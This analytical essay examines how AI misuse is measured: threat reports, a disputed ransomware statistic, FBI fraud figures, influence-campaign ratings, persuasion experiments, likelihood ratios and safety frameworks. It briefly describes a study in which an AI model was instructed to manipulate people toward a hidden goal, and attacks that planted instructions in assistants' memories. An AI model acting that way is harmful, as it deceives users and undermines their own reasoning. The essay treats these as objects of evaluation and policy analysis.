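Selection may explain some of this disagreement, because a beginner who fails is unlikely to appear in a review of notable cases. The people in Anthropic's examples are also more skilled than its conclusion implies. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates, but they were studying in a school of computer engineering, and one had interned at a security company. Guru and colleagues found that technical sophistication was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28), but everyone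 in their data had done enough to be banned, so the data leave out most beginners who failed. On present evidence, Talos's view is safer to accept for complete novices, while Anthropic's is more convincing for people with moderate skills, who can now attempt work that used to take a team.

OpenAI's reports provide more evidence about the range of misuse than about how it changes over time. Between February 2024 and October 2025, the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, a count that depends on all four factors in the selection model. The October 2025 report also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. That ratio is probably too high, because scammers, unlike people checking a suspicious message, have a reason to hide what they are doing.

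In February 2026 OpenAI stressed that attackers typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June, describes two clusters of accounts, probably from China, one of which blamed data centres for rising electricity prices. The newest report in the series, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers a research centre in Latin America that Russians secretly controlled and Iranian operators who posed as journalists. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), much of what the centre published appeared to be original work by local staff who didn't know whom they were working for. AI helped with other parts of the operation, such as forging leaked documents.

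### What became of "no new capabilities"

In October 2025 OpenAI reported "no evidence of new tactics" in the cyber operations it had disrupted, and no sign that its models had given attackers novel offensive capabilities. One phishing group became somewhat more efficient but still left implausible contact details in its email signatures. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, described a long-running pattern of attackers using AI to automate and improve established methods rather than invent new ones. In February 2026 Google similarly reported productivity gains but no "breakthrough capabilities" among government-backed hackers or propagandists.

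Anthropic's reports had already begun to diverge in November 2025, starting with the one on the largely automated espionage campaign. By September 2026, the company reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In most of the cyber operations it reviewed, AI executed or directed the attack instead of just giving advice.

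Even so, Anthropic says that none of these operations depended on a wholly new technique. The attackers relied on stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched equipment, as they had before, but the cost of the labour changed.

The older and newer verdicts are compatible because a capability can be new to the world or only new to the person using it. The verdict in the 2025 reports was mostly that attackers had not gained capabilities new to the world. Most of the 2026 evidence concerns people who gained capabilities that were new to them, such as the activist who, apparently alone, broke into 14 organisations and built a search engine for the stolen personal data. Such cases matter for measurement because a person who gains an old capability can do as much harm as one who invents something.

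"No novel capabilities" would now also be a misleading summary of what AI gives attackers. The activist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and it worked on at least four sites. The Chinese-speaking group ran a program that searched for unknown flaws around the clock, and one part of it produced more than a dozen possible ones in a month. Talos also found skilled users assembling collections of undisclosed flaws to report or sell. People were finding new flaws long before AI, so none of this amounts to a new kind of attack.

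Attackers probably changed between the two verdicts, because models improved over that period. How much they changed is harder to tell from the wording of the reports, which come from different companies with different users and definitions. No company has published the same test of novelty at regular intervals.

### What outsiders can check

Security researchers sharply criticized Anthropic's November 2025 report on the espionage campaign because it contained almost nothing that anyone else could verify. Security firms normally publish indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses, domain names and files an attacker used, so that others can search their own systems for them. Anthropic's report included none, so readers had to rely on the company's account of what happened and how much of it Claude did.

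The September 2026 review includes details that outsiders can check. It lists addresses and domains for several operations and names malware and the dating apps. It also points to outside evidence. Microsoft had reported in July 2026 on how a Russian espionage group attacked hotel guests over the Wi-Fi, and All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed who was involved in the African radio operation. The review also names the French advertising agency that Anthropic holds responsible for about 70 fake news sites, so the agency and others can dispute the specific claim.

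Outsiders still have little information for checking other cases. Anthropic withholds the institutions, countries and biological agents in its cases of biological misuse, because the people involved are working scientists and it does not claim that they meant harm. This is defensible, but it leaves those cases as hard to check as the 2025 report was.

Indicators also confirm only part of a report's account. A company that finds one of the listed addresses in its network logs learns that the attacker's server was real and had contacted it, but not whether a person or a model was typing the commands. The evidence for that is in the conversations, which Anthropic holds and outsiders have not examined.

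In the same review, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse. This method is more informative than collecting notable cases because Anthropic chose the period and the group of users before it looked, so the results include harmless cases too. Anthropic did not publish the number in each category, so readers cannot estimate what share of the efforts had notable potential for misuse.

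## Establishing AI's part in an incident and the damage done

Finding a chatbot among a criminal's tools shows that AI was involved, but not whether it made any difference or how much damage followed. Suppose a gang uses a chatbot to translate its messages and steals $100,000, but would have stolen $80,000 with a human translator. The chatbot added $20,000, so a headline about "$100,000 of AI fraud" would overstate AI's contribution fivefold, even though AI was involved and the total is correct.

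Each part of that sum needs its own evidence. Account records can show that the gang used a chatbot, and bank records can show the loss. The $80,000 is a counterfactual, so investigators have to estimate it from similar gangs that did not use AI.

### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks

Ransomware is malicious software that locks computers until their owner pays. In the working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of the four authors were at the MIT Sloan business school, and the other two worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

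The paper counts 2,811 attacks and attributes 2,272 of them (80.83%) to "AI-enabled Threat Actors". The second figure is the number of all attacks listed for eight groups that the authors believed used AI. Under this rule, if one LockBit member had once asked a chatbot to correct a ransom note, all 815 of the gang's attacks would count as AI-driven.

The total of 2,811 attacks is also wrong. A table later in the paper lists ten ransomware groups whose attacks in 2024 alone add up to exactly that number, so the total seems to leave out 2023 and every other group. If so, the 80% is the eight groups' share of attacks by those ten groups, not of all attacks. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the ten most reported kinds of ransomware made up only 56.8% of reported incidents in 2025. If the ten groups had a similar share in 2024, the eight would have carried out about 46%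 of all attacks, even under the paper's own rule.

The evidence that these groups used AI was also thin. For Akira, which had 314 attacks, Siegel and colleagues cited a web page warning that the group was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", the year after the attacks they counted. They had a more relevant source for FunkSec, a report by the security firm Check Point that describes the group as powered by AI. Counting only FunkSec's 74 attacks would have given 2.6%.

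Security researchers Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins ridiculed the paper, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. According to Advania, an IT services company, the main objections were that the authors never defined "powered by AI" or explained how they knew a group used it, and that some of the groups they named had shut down before 2023. The paper does include defunct groups such as Maze and Conti as examples of AI-powered ransomware, but they aren't among the eight whose attacks make up the 2,272, so removing them would not change the 80%. Beaumont also pointed to a conflict of interest, saying that Safe Security, which sells AI security products, pays MIT Sloan and has the lead researcher on its board.

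Beaumont's other argument, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, is based on incident responders' records, which show that attackers still get in with stolen passwords or through unpatched equipment. This is good evidence that AI had not changed how most attacks begin. But an attacker who gets in with a stolen password may still have used AI to write the malware, so the records do not establish Beaumont's conclusion that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing".

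Techzine reported that MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. By then the figure had spread, and Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, had written that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence". This distorted the paper only slightly, because the paper had already shifted from describing attacks by groups that use AI to describing attacks that AI "drives".

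### What official fraud figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. It labelled 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) as AI-related, and these accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the reported losses.

A complaint gets the label if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so someone who put money into a fake AI trading fund would count even if a person wrote every message from the fraudsters. But someone who paid a false invoice because an AI-written email looked exactly like a supplier's would not count unless they suspected AI and mentioned it. The $893 million is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the losses in which AI played a part.

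Only 16 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints mentioned AI. That is 0.4%, far below 80%, but it may be too low because a company whose files are locked can't easily tell how the attacker wrote the software.

Victims probably also miss much of the AI use in email fraud. Of 24,768 complaints about business email compromise, 135 (about 0.5%) mentioned AI. The academic study of emails that Barracuda had caught estimated that AI wrote 14% of the business email compromise messages among them by April 2025. The two figures measure different things, since most of the emails Barracuda caught presumably never cost anyone money, but that difference alone can't easily explain a gap of about 25 times.

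The FBI makes a similar point about investment scams. It says AI-related complaints account for $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses, "demonstrating that many victims do not realize" how far AI may be involved. Many victims probably don't realise this, but these figures don't show it, because they would be the same if the other scammers had used no AI.

The report could also leave the impression that AI makes fraud more lucrative. The average loss in AI-related complaints was almost twice the average for all complaints. Dividing the FBI's losses by its complaint counts shows where most of that difference comes from:

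| Average reported loss | All complaints | AI-related complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Every type | $20,700 | $39,900 |
| Investment fraud | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Everything else | $13,100 | $14,500 |

Investment fraud costs victims far more than other crimes, and it makes up 19% of the AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Outside investment fraud, the average loss in AI-related complaints is just 11% higher. Within investment fraud, it is 22% higher, which could mean that AI helps scammers take more from each victim, or that people who have lost their savings write longer complaints, with more chances to mention AI.

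Nobody can calculate a trend from these figures yet. In its three-year comparison for people over 60, the FBI notes that it did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024. If the 2026 figure is higher, some of the rise may come from victims becoming quicker to suspect AI.

The losses are uncertain for reasons unrelated to AI. The FBI's $32 million figure for ransomware leaves out lost business, wages and repairs, and some victims report no amount. Many fraud victims never report the crime. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) contrasts a record $15.9 billion in reported scam losses with estimates of more than $500 billion a year. If the true total is near the higher estimate, a small change in who reports could hide any change that AI causes.

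Incident databases record events that drew attention. The OECD's incident monitor links each entry to news articles, so the number of entries depends partly on what journalists cover. An AI system writes the summary of each event and the reasons for including it, which can introduce mistakes. For example, the OECD's entry *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* reports that "Over 50 companies" planted instructions in assistants' memories. Microsoft had caught 31 companies doing this, and the system may have confused them with the 50 prompts they used.

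More seriously, the same entry classes the harm as "realized" because Microsoft had tracked attempts, but attempts don't show that any recommendation changed. Anyone who counts the monitor's entries as cases of harm would include this one.

### Rating influence campaigns by how far they spread

Propaganda usually leaves no financial loss to add up, so investigators tend to measure how far it spreads. In 2020 the Brookings Institution, a think tank, published the breakout scale, a six-level measure of spread by Ben Nimmo, who is now an investigator at OpenAI. A message breaks out when it spreads beyond the community where the operators planted it.

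| Level | What has happened | Example from OpenAI's reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The campaign stays within one community on one platform | False claims on X that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised |
| 2 | It breaks out on one platform, or appears on several without breaking out | The highest rating among five campaigns in May 2024 |
| 3 | It breaks out on several platforms, but mainstream media don't pick it up | Newstop Africa, as first rated in October 2024 |
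| 4 | Mainstream media carry its claims | The Iranian fake journalists, October 2026 |
| 5 | Celebrities or other influential people amplify it | The Russian-controlled research centre, October 2026 |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response, or to violence or a call for it | None |

*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the two campaigns from October 2026 were the first that OpenAI had rated as high-impact. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reported that the company rated none of its first five campaigns above 2. OpenAI gave the two campaigns it described in June 2026 a 1 and a 2. The higher ratings in October can't show whether campaigns in general are spreading further, because OpenAI has rated only a few cases that it chose to publish.

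The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Getting articles into established outlets raises a campaign to level 4. The operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, but these seem to have drawn little attention, so a single rating for the whole campaign hides the difference between the articles and the comments.

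The Russian operators used a fake persona called Mia Clark to run the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They were mainly trying to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Antoniuk reported that some of their false claims spread far enough to draw official denials. A denial shows that a claim reached people in authority, but it isn't the policy response that level 6 requires.

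The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI mostly did not see them using its models to create material for the campaign. AI was certainly involved, and the campaign spread further than any other OpenAI had described, but there is little reason to think that AI caused most of the spread. AI is most likely to have contributed through the forged documents, which the operators did make with ChatGPT. To judge that contribution, we would need to know whether they could have made equally convincing forgeries by hand.

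*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) describes operatives who used the chatbot to update their bosses, reporting that news outlets had picked up their stories. These updates gave OpenAI an unusual view of what the operatives thought they had achieved. But people who report to a boss have a reason to exaggerate, so an investigator should check each claimed success against what the outlets published.

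The scale is a limited measure of damage because it doesn't count how many people saw a message or changed their minds. One repost by a celebrity can lift a campaign to level 5 even if the celebrity's followers laugh at it. The levels are also only a ranking, so a campaign rated 4 hasn't necessarily done twice as much damage as one rated 2.

Later evidence can undermine a rating, as it did for Newstop Africa, a propaganda outlet. OpenAI put it at level 3 on the breakout scale in 2024, largely because of apparent partnerships with other organisations. When OpenAI checked again in 2025, the outlet's X account had 172 followers and its most successful post had four reposts. Its 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had shared them elsewhere or cited them in the media. The breakout scale was not designed to measure whether those views changed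 any opinions.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes the related criticism that the scale suits campaigns that try to go viral but works less well for others. An operator who privately shows a forged memo to ten legislators doesn't want it to spread. The memo could sway a vote, but the campaign would stay at level 1 unless an investigator connected the memo to the vote.

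### A propaganda site before and after AI

Researchers can better estimate AI's contribution when a campaign adopts it partway through. Wack and colleagues (2025), in *PNAS Nexus*, studied DCWeekly, a propaganda site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. The site began using a language model to help produce its articles, so the researchers could compare the operation before and after the change.

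After the site began using AI, it published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects. Wack and colleagues ran a survey experiment with articles from both periods and found that the AI-assisted ones were as persuasive as the earlier ones. This evidence suggests that AI let the site produce more without losing quality, the same advantage it gave mass phishers.

This is better evidence of AI's effect than a breakout rating because it has a baseline, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate AI's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time. The site's owners may have hired more staff or received more money, perhaps as part of the same expansion that led them to try AI. There could also have been more news to write about.

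Comparing a site that adopts AI with similar sites that don't would help isolate AI's effect. Suppose the site goes from 10 articles a day to 25 after adopting AI, while the similar sites go from 10 to 15 over the same months. Looking only at the first site's output before and after adoption would attribute 15 extra articles a day to AI. Subtracting the five that the other sites added leaves 10. This is still an estimate, since it assumes the sites would otherwise have grown alike, but it removes the effect of changes common to all of them.

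The survey experiment has a different weakness, because it shows people an article they might never have come across and measures only what happens once they read it. Doubling the number of articles doesn't double the number of readers, particularly on a site that few people visit. The articles' subjects also changed, and an article about a more emotive topic might persuade people for reasons that have nothing to do with who wrote it.

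### From one conversation to a campaign

AI can be very persuasive when someone is willing to talk to it. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat champion debaters at changing people's minds. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter because people often say they agree with an argument but don't act on it.

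Persuasion experiments don't show that an AI-run influence campaign is more effective than a human one, because participants in an experiment have agreed to have the conversation, whereas a propagandist first has to find people and keep their attention.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something closer to a campaign, with 3,160 participants. In the covert version, a chatbot argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

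This is strong evidence against multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of weeks in a campaign, but weaker evidence that hiding the intent makes persuasion fail. The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, while the open one could spend the whole conversation on it, so the open version may have worked better because people heard more of the argument. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give everyone the same arguments in conversations of the same length and tell only half the participants that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

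A small effect can matter if it reaches enough people. If we treat each percentage point as one person in a hundred changing sides, a 21-point shift among 1,000 people changes 210 minds, while a 1-point shift among 100,000 people changes 1,000. The developer of a popular assistant could reach that many users, but the operators in OpenAI's October cases could not, because they didn't control the assistants their audiences used. They had to rely on articles, comments and forged documents, which neither persuasion experiment tested.

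Developers would find it convenient to predict such effects from transcripts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, tested whether this is possible with the company's own Gemini 3 Pro. Its nine studies involved 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India and covered public policy, finance and health. The paper defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by misrepresenting information.

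Participants first rated their belief on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then talked to a model instructed to use specific manipulative techniques to pursue a hidden goal. Others talked to a model that had the hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone and had no instructions to manipulate. A control group read information cards instead. Everyone then rated their belief again and could act on it, including by committing money.

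The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much they changed. A reviewer who counts these techniques in transcripts could therefore misjudge which of two models is more dangerous. A model that pressures people clumsily may put them off, while another may change more minds with a few well-chosen claims.

Part of the reason may be that the study counted every change in belief or behaviour as a success, including changes that came from honest arguments. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure persuasive rather than manipulative efficacy. The control group's cards were also deliberately one-sided, so the comparison shows what the conversation added to biased rather than balanced information. Results differed between subjects and countries, so a test on American political opinions may be a poor guide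 to health decisions in India.

Counting manipulative techniques in transcripts is still useful for the narrower purpose of measuring how often a model attempts manipulation, which Akbulut and colleagues regard as wrong in itself, even when it fails. To measure how often it succeeds, researchers have to follow the people the model talked to.

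## Combining evidence of different kinds

A regulator deciding whether to restrict a model might have a laboratory trial that found no uplift, a threat report about one alarming campaign, and fraud statistics that hardly mention AI. Averaging them would make no sense, but one test works for all three. A finding supports a claim only as far as it is likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

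likelihood ratio = chance of the finding if the claim is true ÷ chance of the finding if the claim is false

Multiplying the odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. If the ratio is 1, the finding leaves the odds unchanged, however striking it is.

### What a null result is worth

Suppose a trial has a 40% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't there, and it finds nothing. That would happen 60% of the time if the effect were real and 95% of the time if it weren't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.95, or about 0.63. Someone who gave the effect a 50% chance beforehand (odds of 1 to 1) should lower that to 39%, so the result is only weak evidence against the effect. If the trial had found an effect, the ratio would have been 0.40 / 0.05, or 8, and the probability would have risen to 89%.

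The 40% is the trial's power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power for the smallest effect that matters for safety, because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than raising a false alarm. A null result from such a trial would have a ratio of about 0.05 and would lower the probability from 50% to 5%.

Vaccaro and colleagues list one evaluation in which people using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as the comparison group on a weapons-planning task, but the difference was not statistically significant. That result does not show that the model had no effect. For such cases, they recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers choose in advance the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether the data rule it out.

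The conclusion depends on the effect size researchers choose as the threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues rules out a gain that large, but not a doubling. For phishing, where an attacker can try thousands of targets, a doubling would matter a great deal, so a fivefold threshold would be far too lenient.

A positive result is weaker evidence when researchers test many outcomes. With ten independent outcomes and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. If the effect were real for all ten, a trial with 40% power for each would detect at least one of them 99% of the time. The ratio for "at least one outcome was significant" is about 2.5, compared with 8 for a single outcome tested alone. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to correct for this only leniently, so that they don't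 overlook real dangers. Lenient correction is sensible for deciding what to investigate further, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger.

### "No serious AI campaign has been seen, so the risk is small"

This argument has three premises: nobody has seen such a campaign, somebody would have noticed and reported one if it had happened, and the future will resemble the past.

Anthropic has reported real cases of AI misuse in hacking and fraud, including a largely automated espionage campaign and fraudulent dating apps. The claim that nobody has seen a real case is more plausible for biological weapons, where Anthropic doesn't accuse anyone in its published cases of intending harm.

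The absence of public reports is usually weak evidence that no AI-assisted campaign took place, because a campaign could easily go unreported. Suppose investigators have a 50% chance of noticing a campaign, a 50% chance of then recognising AI's part in it, and a 60% chance of then publishing. Only 15% of such campaigns would become public, so the absence of reports has a likelihood ratio of 0.85. It would lower the probability that a campaign took place from 50% to 46%. If 95% of such campaigns became public, it would lower that probability to 5%.

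A defender of the argument can reply that the worry is about many campaigns, not one. If there had been 20, each with an independent 15% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing of none would be 0.85^20, or about 4%. A lack of public reports can therefore be good evidence against many campaigns even when it is poor evidence against a single one. Large harms also show up whether or not anyone recognises AI's part in them. For example, a doubling of bank fraud would appear in the banks' losses.

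Experts have also feared threats that never came. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) recall that American government analysts worried in the 1980s that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into US networks. That didn't happen, but criminals did use encryption to hide what they were doing. The example only partly supports the defender, because anyone watching for Soviet hackers would have missed the criminals' use of encryption.

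The calculation with 20 campaigns fails if they all go unseen for the same reason, such as a gap in a company's classifiers, because 20 attackers missed through the same gap would be no easier to detect than one. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report of that name, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap of this kind that it had not noticed earlier, and revised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

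Even a reliable record of past misuse may not predict future misuse. Goldstein and Sastry note that people who ignored earlier AI tools may take up later ones. A year with little misuse of weaker models is therefore limited evidence about how much people will misuse stronger models.

### "The model performs the task in a test, so harm will follow"

This argument holds only if attackers also adopt the model and can do more harm with it than with other tools. Goldstein and Sastry describe a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and give instructions for making them. The exercise attracted attention from policymakers and the media, but nobody had compared the chatbot with a search engine. Later studies that made this comparison had less clear results.

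Suppose 95% of models that would lead to serious harm pass a certain test, but so do 60% of models that wouldn't. Passing has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. Failing has a ratio of 0.05 / 0.40, or about 0.13, so it is much more informative. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI similarly says that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous level of capability, but that passing them doesn't establish that a model has reached it.

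A model's failure on a test is informative only if the testers tried hard enough to get it to succeed. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. In one study they cite, a model did better when researchers added "Take a deep breath" to the request. A tester who gives up early may therefore mistake a poor prompt for an incapable model. For this reason, OpenAI treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

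The argument is most convincing for rare catastrophes, because a handful of people misusing AI could be enough to cause one. If a billion people use AI and one in 100 million would try to make a weapon with it, that is ten people. Tests are also the only direct evidence a developer can have about a new model before anyone outside the company uses it.

This is a good case for precautions, but it doesn't show that the model adds anything. If those ten people could get the same help from a search engine, restricting the model would achieve little. For phishing, ten adopters would hardly change the national total, so a forecast of more fraud needs evidence of wide adoption as well.

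### The PPOu framework

Goldstein, then at Georgetown University, and Sastry, then at OpenAI, designed the PPOu framework for judging how likely people are to use an AI system for a particular malicious purpose. The name stands for the framework's three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use.

At the plausibility stage, testers establish whether an AI system can do a given harmful task at all. They accept evidence from red-teaming by people or by other models, and success at a similar task can count. For example, a system that designs new harmless chemicals might plausibly design harmful ones. One success is enough, so testers still don't know whether the system is reliable, cheap or better than the alternatives.

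Performance tests address that uncertainty with benchmarks, experiments and estimates of an attacker's costs. In a field experiment that Goldstein and Sastry cite, Kreps and Kriner sent human-written and AI-written letters to 7,132 American state legislators, as if from constituents. The legislators answered the AI-written ones only a few percent less often, so someone could plausibly use a model to fake public opinion. The experiment didn't show whether anyone would do so or whether legislators' offices would notice. Researchers can't find out by giving the tool to a real propaganda agency, because that would be unethical.

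Observed use is what people do with the system in practice. The evidence comes from companies' monitoring, journalists, investigators working from public sources, and incident databases. Goldstein and Sastry recommend recording the application, the actor and the frequency, because any of these may differ from what the testers expected. For example, a terrorist group might use a model to plan logistics and never ask it about chemistry. This evidence leaves uncertainty about future systems and about undetected cases, which may differ systematically from the detected ones.

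The stages don't have to happen in order. An unexpected case of misuse can lead testers back to the plausibility stage with a new Y to examine. But an acknowledged limitation of the framework is that it can only reduce uncertainty about dangers that someone has thought of.

The framework also fits some harms in this field poorly. Someone who writes poisoned documents by hand isn't using any system X, and a gang that combines three models would have to be assessed three times. The framework has no separate stage for damage, although Goldstein and Sastry say that observed use can show how severe a misuse is. It is best for working out which kind of evidence is missing. It doesn't provide a way to weigh a strong result at one stage against a weak one at another, but likelihood ratios help with that.

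### When two sources count as one

If two findings are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two independent reports, each with a ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 9, which raises a probability of 50% to 90%. If the second report repeats the data in the first, the combined ratio is still 3 and the probability is 75%. For example, Verizon's figures on attackers' use of AI add little to Anthropic's, because they come mostly from the same accounts. Several newspaper articles about OpenAI's October 2026 report likewise count as one investigation.

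Partly dependent sources are harder to combine. Visokay's team and Pew used the same detector and web archive but sampled and corrected the data differently. Both found that AI text is increasing, so a mistake in either team's calculations is less likely to explain the result, but a bias in the archive could have affected both.

The findings from Talos and Anthropic are closer to independent, since an error in Anthropic's account data could not have affected the logs that Talos studied. But neither would easily find a careful criminal who runs an open-weight model on a private machine, so the absence of such people from both sets of findings is only slightly stronger evidence that they are rare than their absence from one.

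### What publishers stand to gain

A publisher's interests affect how likely it is to publish a finding even if the claim the finding supports is false. If a security company would publish an alarming figure 90% of the time when a threat is growing and 60% of the time when it isn't, the publication should raise a reader's odds that the threat is growing by a factor of only 1.5.

AI companies have reasons both to understate and to exaggerate the risks and misuse of their models. Goldstein and Sastry warn that employees who think their company wants to ship a product may play down risks or not test for new ones, and that pressure to release products quickly can lead to weak testing. Outside testers often have to sign non-disclosure agreements, which could discourage them from speaking up. But a company that reports that its model is dangerous also advertises that the model is powerful, and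 one that reports catching spies looks vigilant. A company could also exaggerate misuse to win support for rules that its rivals would find harder to meet.

Security vendors mostly benefit from alarming results, because frightened customers buy protection, but they may understate how much gets past their own products. Campaign groups can have incentives in either direction, depending on their cause. A group that wants tighter rules or raises money to fight disinformation benefits from frightening results, while one that defends open-weight models or opposes regulation benefits from reassuring ones.

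A finding that goes against its publisher's interest deserves extra weight. Anthropic had little reason to invent an eleven-month gap in its own safeguards, so its admission is more credible than a claim that the safeguards worked well would be. But a publisher's interest in a finding doesn't make it false. The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks failed because of its counting method, and would have failed for the same reason without a security company's involvement.

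### How safety rules treat evidence gathered after release

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted the code, which appeared in July 2025 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers severe risks, commits developers of the most advanced models to monitoring them after release. The chapter's suggested methods include watching malware collections, public forums and social media for patterns of use.

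To decide whether a risk is acceptable, companies must define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities. They may add other measures, so the code allows a threshold on observed misuse but doesn't require one. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that setting tiers in advance stops a company from relaxing its standards just before a release. Without a threshold for misuse, a company has more freedom to decide afterwards how much misuse is acceptable.

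Serious incidents and near misses can oblige a company to redo its risk assessment. The code also sets deadlines for a first report to the authorities:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations

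These deadlines depend on the kind of harm, not on how common misuse has become. They also start only when the company learns that its model was involved. If a gang uses a model to steal $50 from each of 10,000 people, and nobody traces the messages back to the model, the company has nothing to report.

The code names four risks that every company must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Ordinary fraud is not among them, though companies must also look for other severe risks. Companies must use capability tiers for the four named risks.

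The public version of OpenAI's framework, which summarises how the company follows the code, has tiers for three of the four risks. It sets none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That argument is sound for influence operations, whose reach depends on what happens outside the model. But the public document sets no threshold for monitoring either, so it doesn't specify what result would make OpenAI restrict a model. This appears to fall short of the code, although the EU's AI Office receives an unredacted version that may contain more.

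OpenAI's benchmark for severe harm is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025 totaled $893 million, which would fall short of this benchmark even if they had all come from one incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a separate document, also ties deployment to capability thresholds. The company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

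Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has a table of "capability or usage" thresholds, but "usage" there means how heavily people rely on AI systems and how much access the systems have, not observed misuse. Those factors matter for sabotage by the AI itself. The policy lists threat intelligence among its protections, as a way to keep checking whether attackers can get around the safeguards. It covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other misuse to the company's usage rules. The changes Anthropic (2026) logged up to version 3.3, in May, don't include a threshold on observed misuse. Version 3.4 took effect in July.

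None of these documents sets a numerical limit on misuse observed after release. Vaccaro and colleagues want regulators to require a review when measured uplift exceeds a fixed ratio, but that threshold would apply to trial results.

A limit on detected misuse can unfairly penalize companies that look harder for it. Suppose a rule required a safety review after 100 confirmed malicious accounts in a month. If two companies each had 1,600 malicious accounts, the one that caught 5% would find 80 and avoid a review, while the one that caught 10% would find 160 and face one. A regulator could avoid this problem by having outsiders review a random sample of accounts at every company, or by tying the limit to harm measured elsewhere, such as bank losses.

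Whatever the rule, the evidence behind it would come from one or more of the following sources:

| Evidence | Question answered | Main bias | Speed | Finding that would change a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Can the model do the task? | Testers may not get the model's best performance | Days to weeks | Failure despite a thorough attempt, with safeguards off |
| Uplift trial | How much does AI help people? | Volunteers and harmless tasks stand in for attackers and attacks | Months to over a year | An interval entirely above or below the smallest gain that matters |
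| Phishing field experiment | Do more people fall for AI-written messages? | Clicks stand in for losses | Months | More stolen logins per target than the attacker's usual method would get |
| Prevalence study | How much text is AI-written? | Detector errors and the choice of sample | Weeks to months | AI-written fraud and total fraud rising together |
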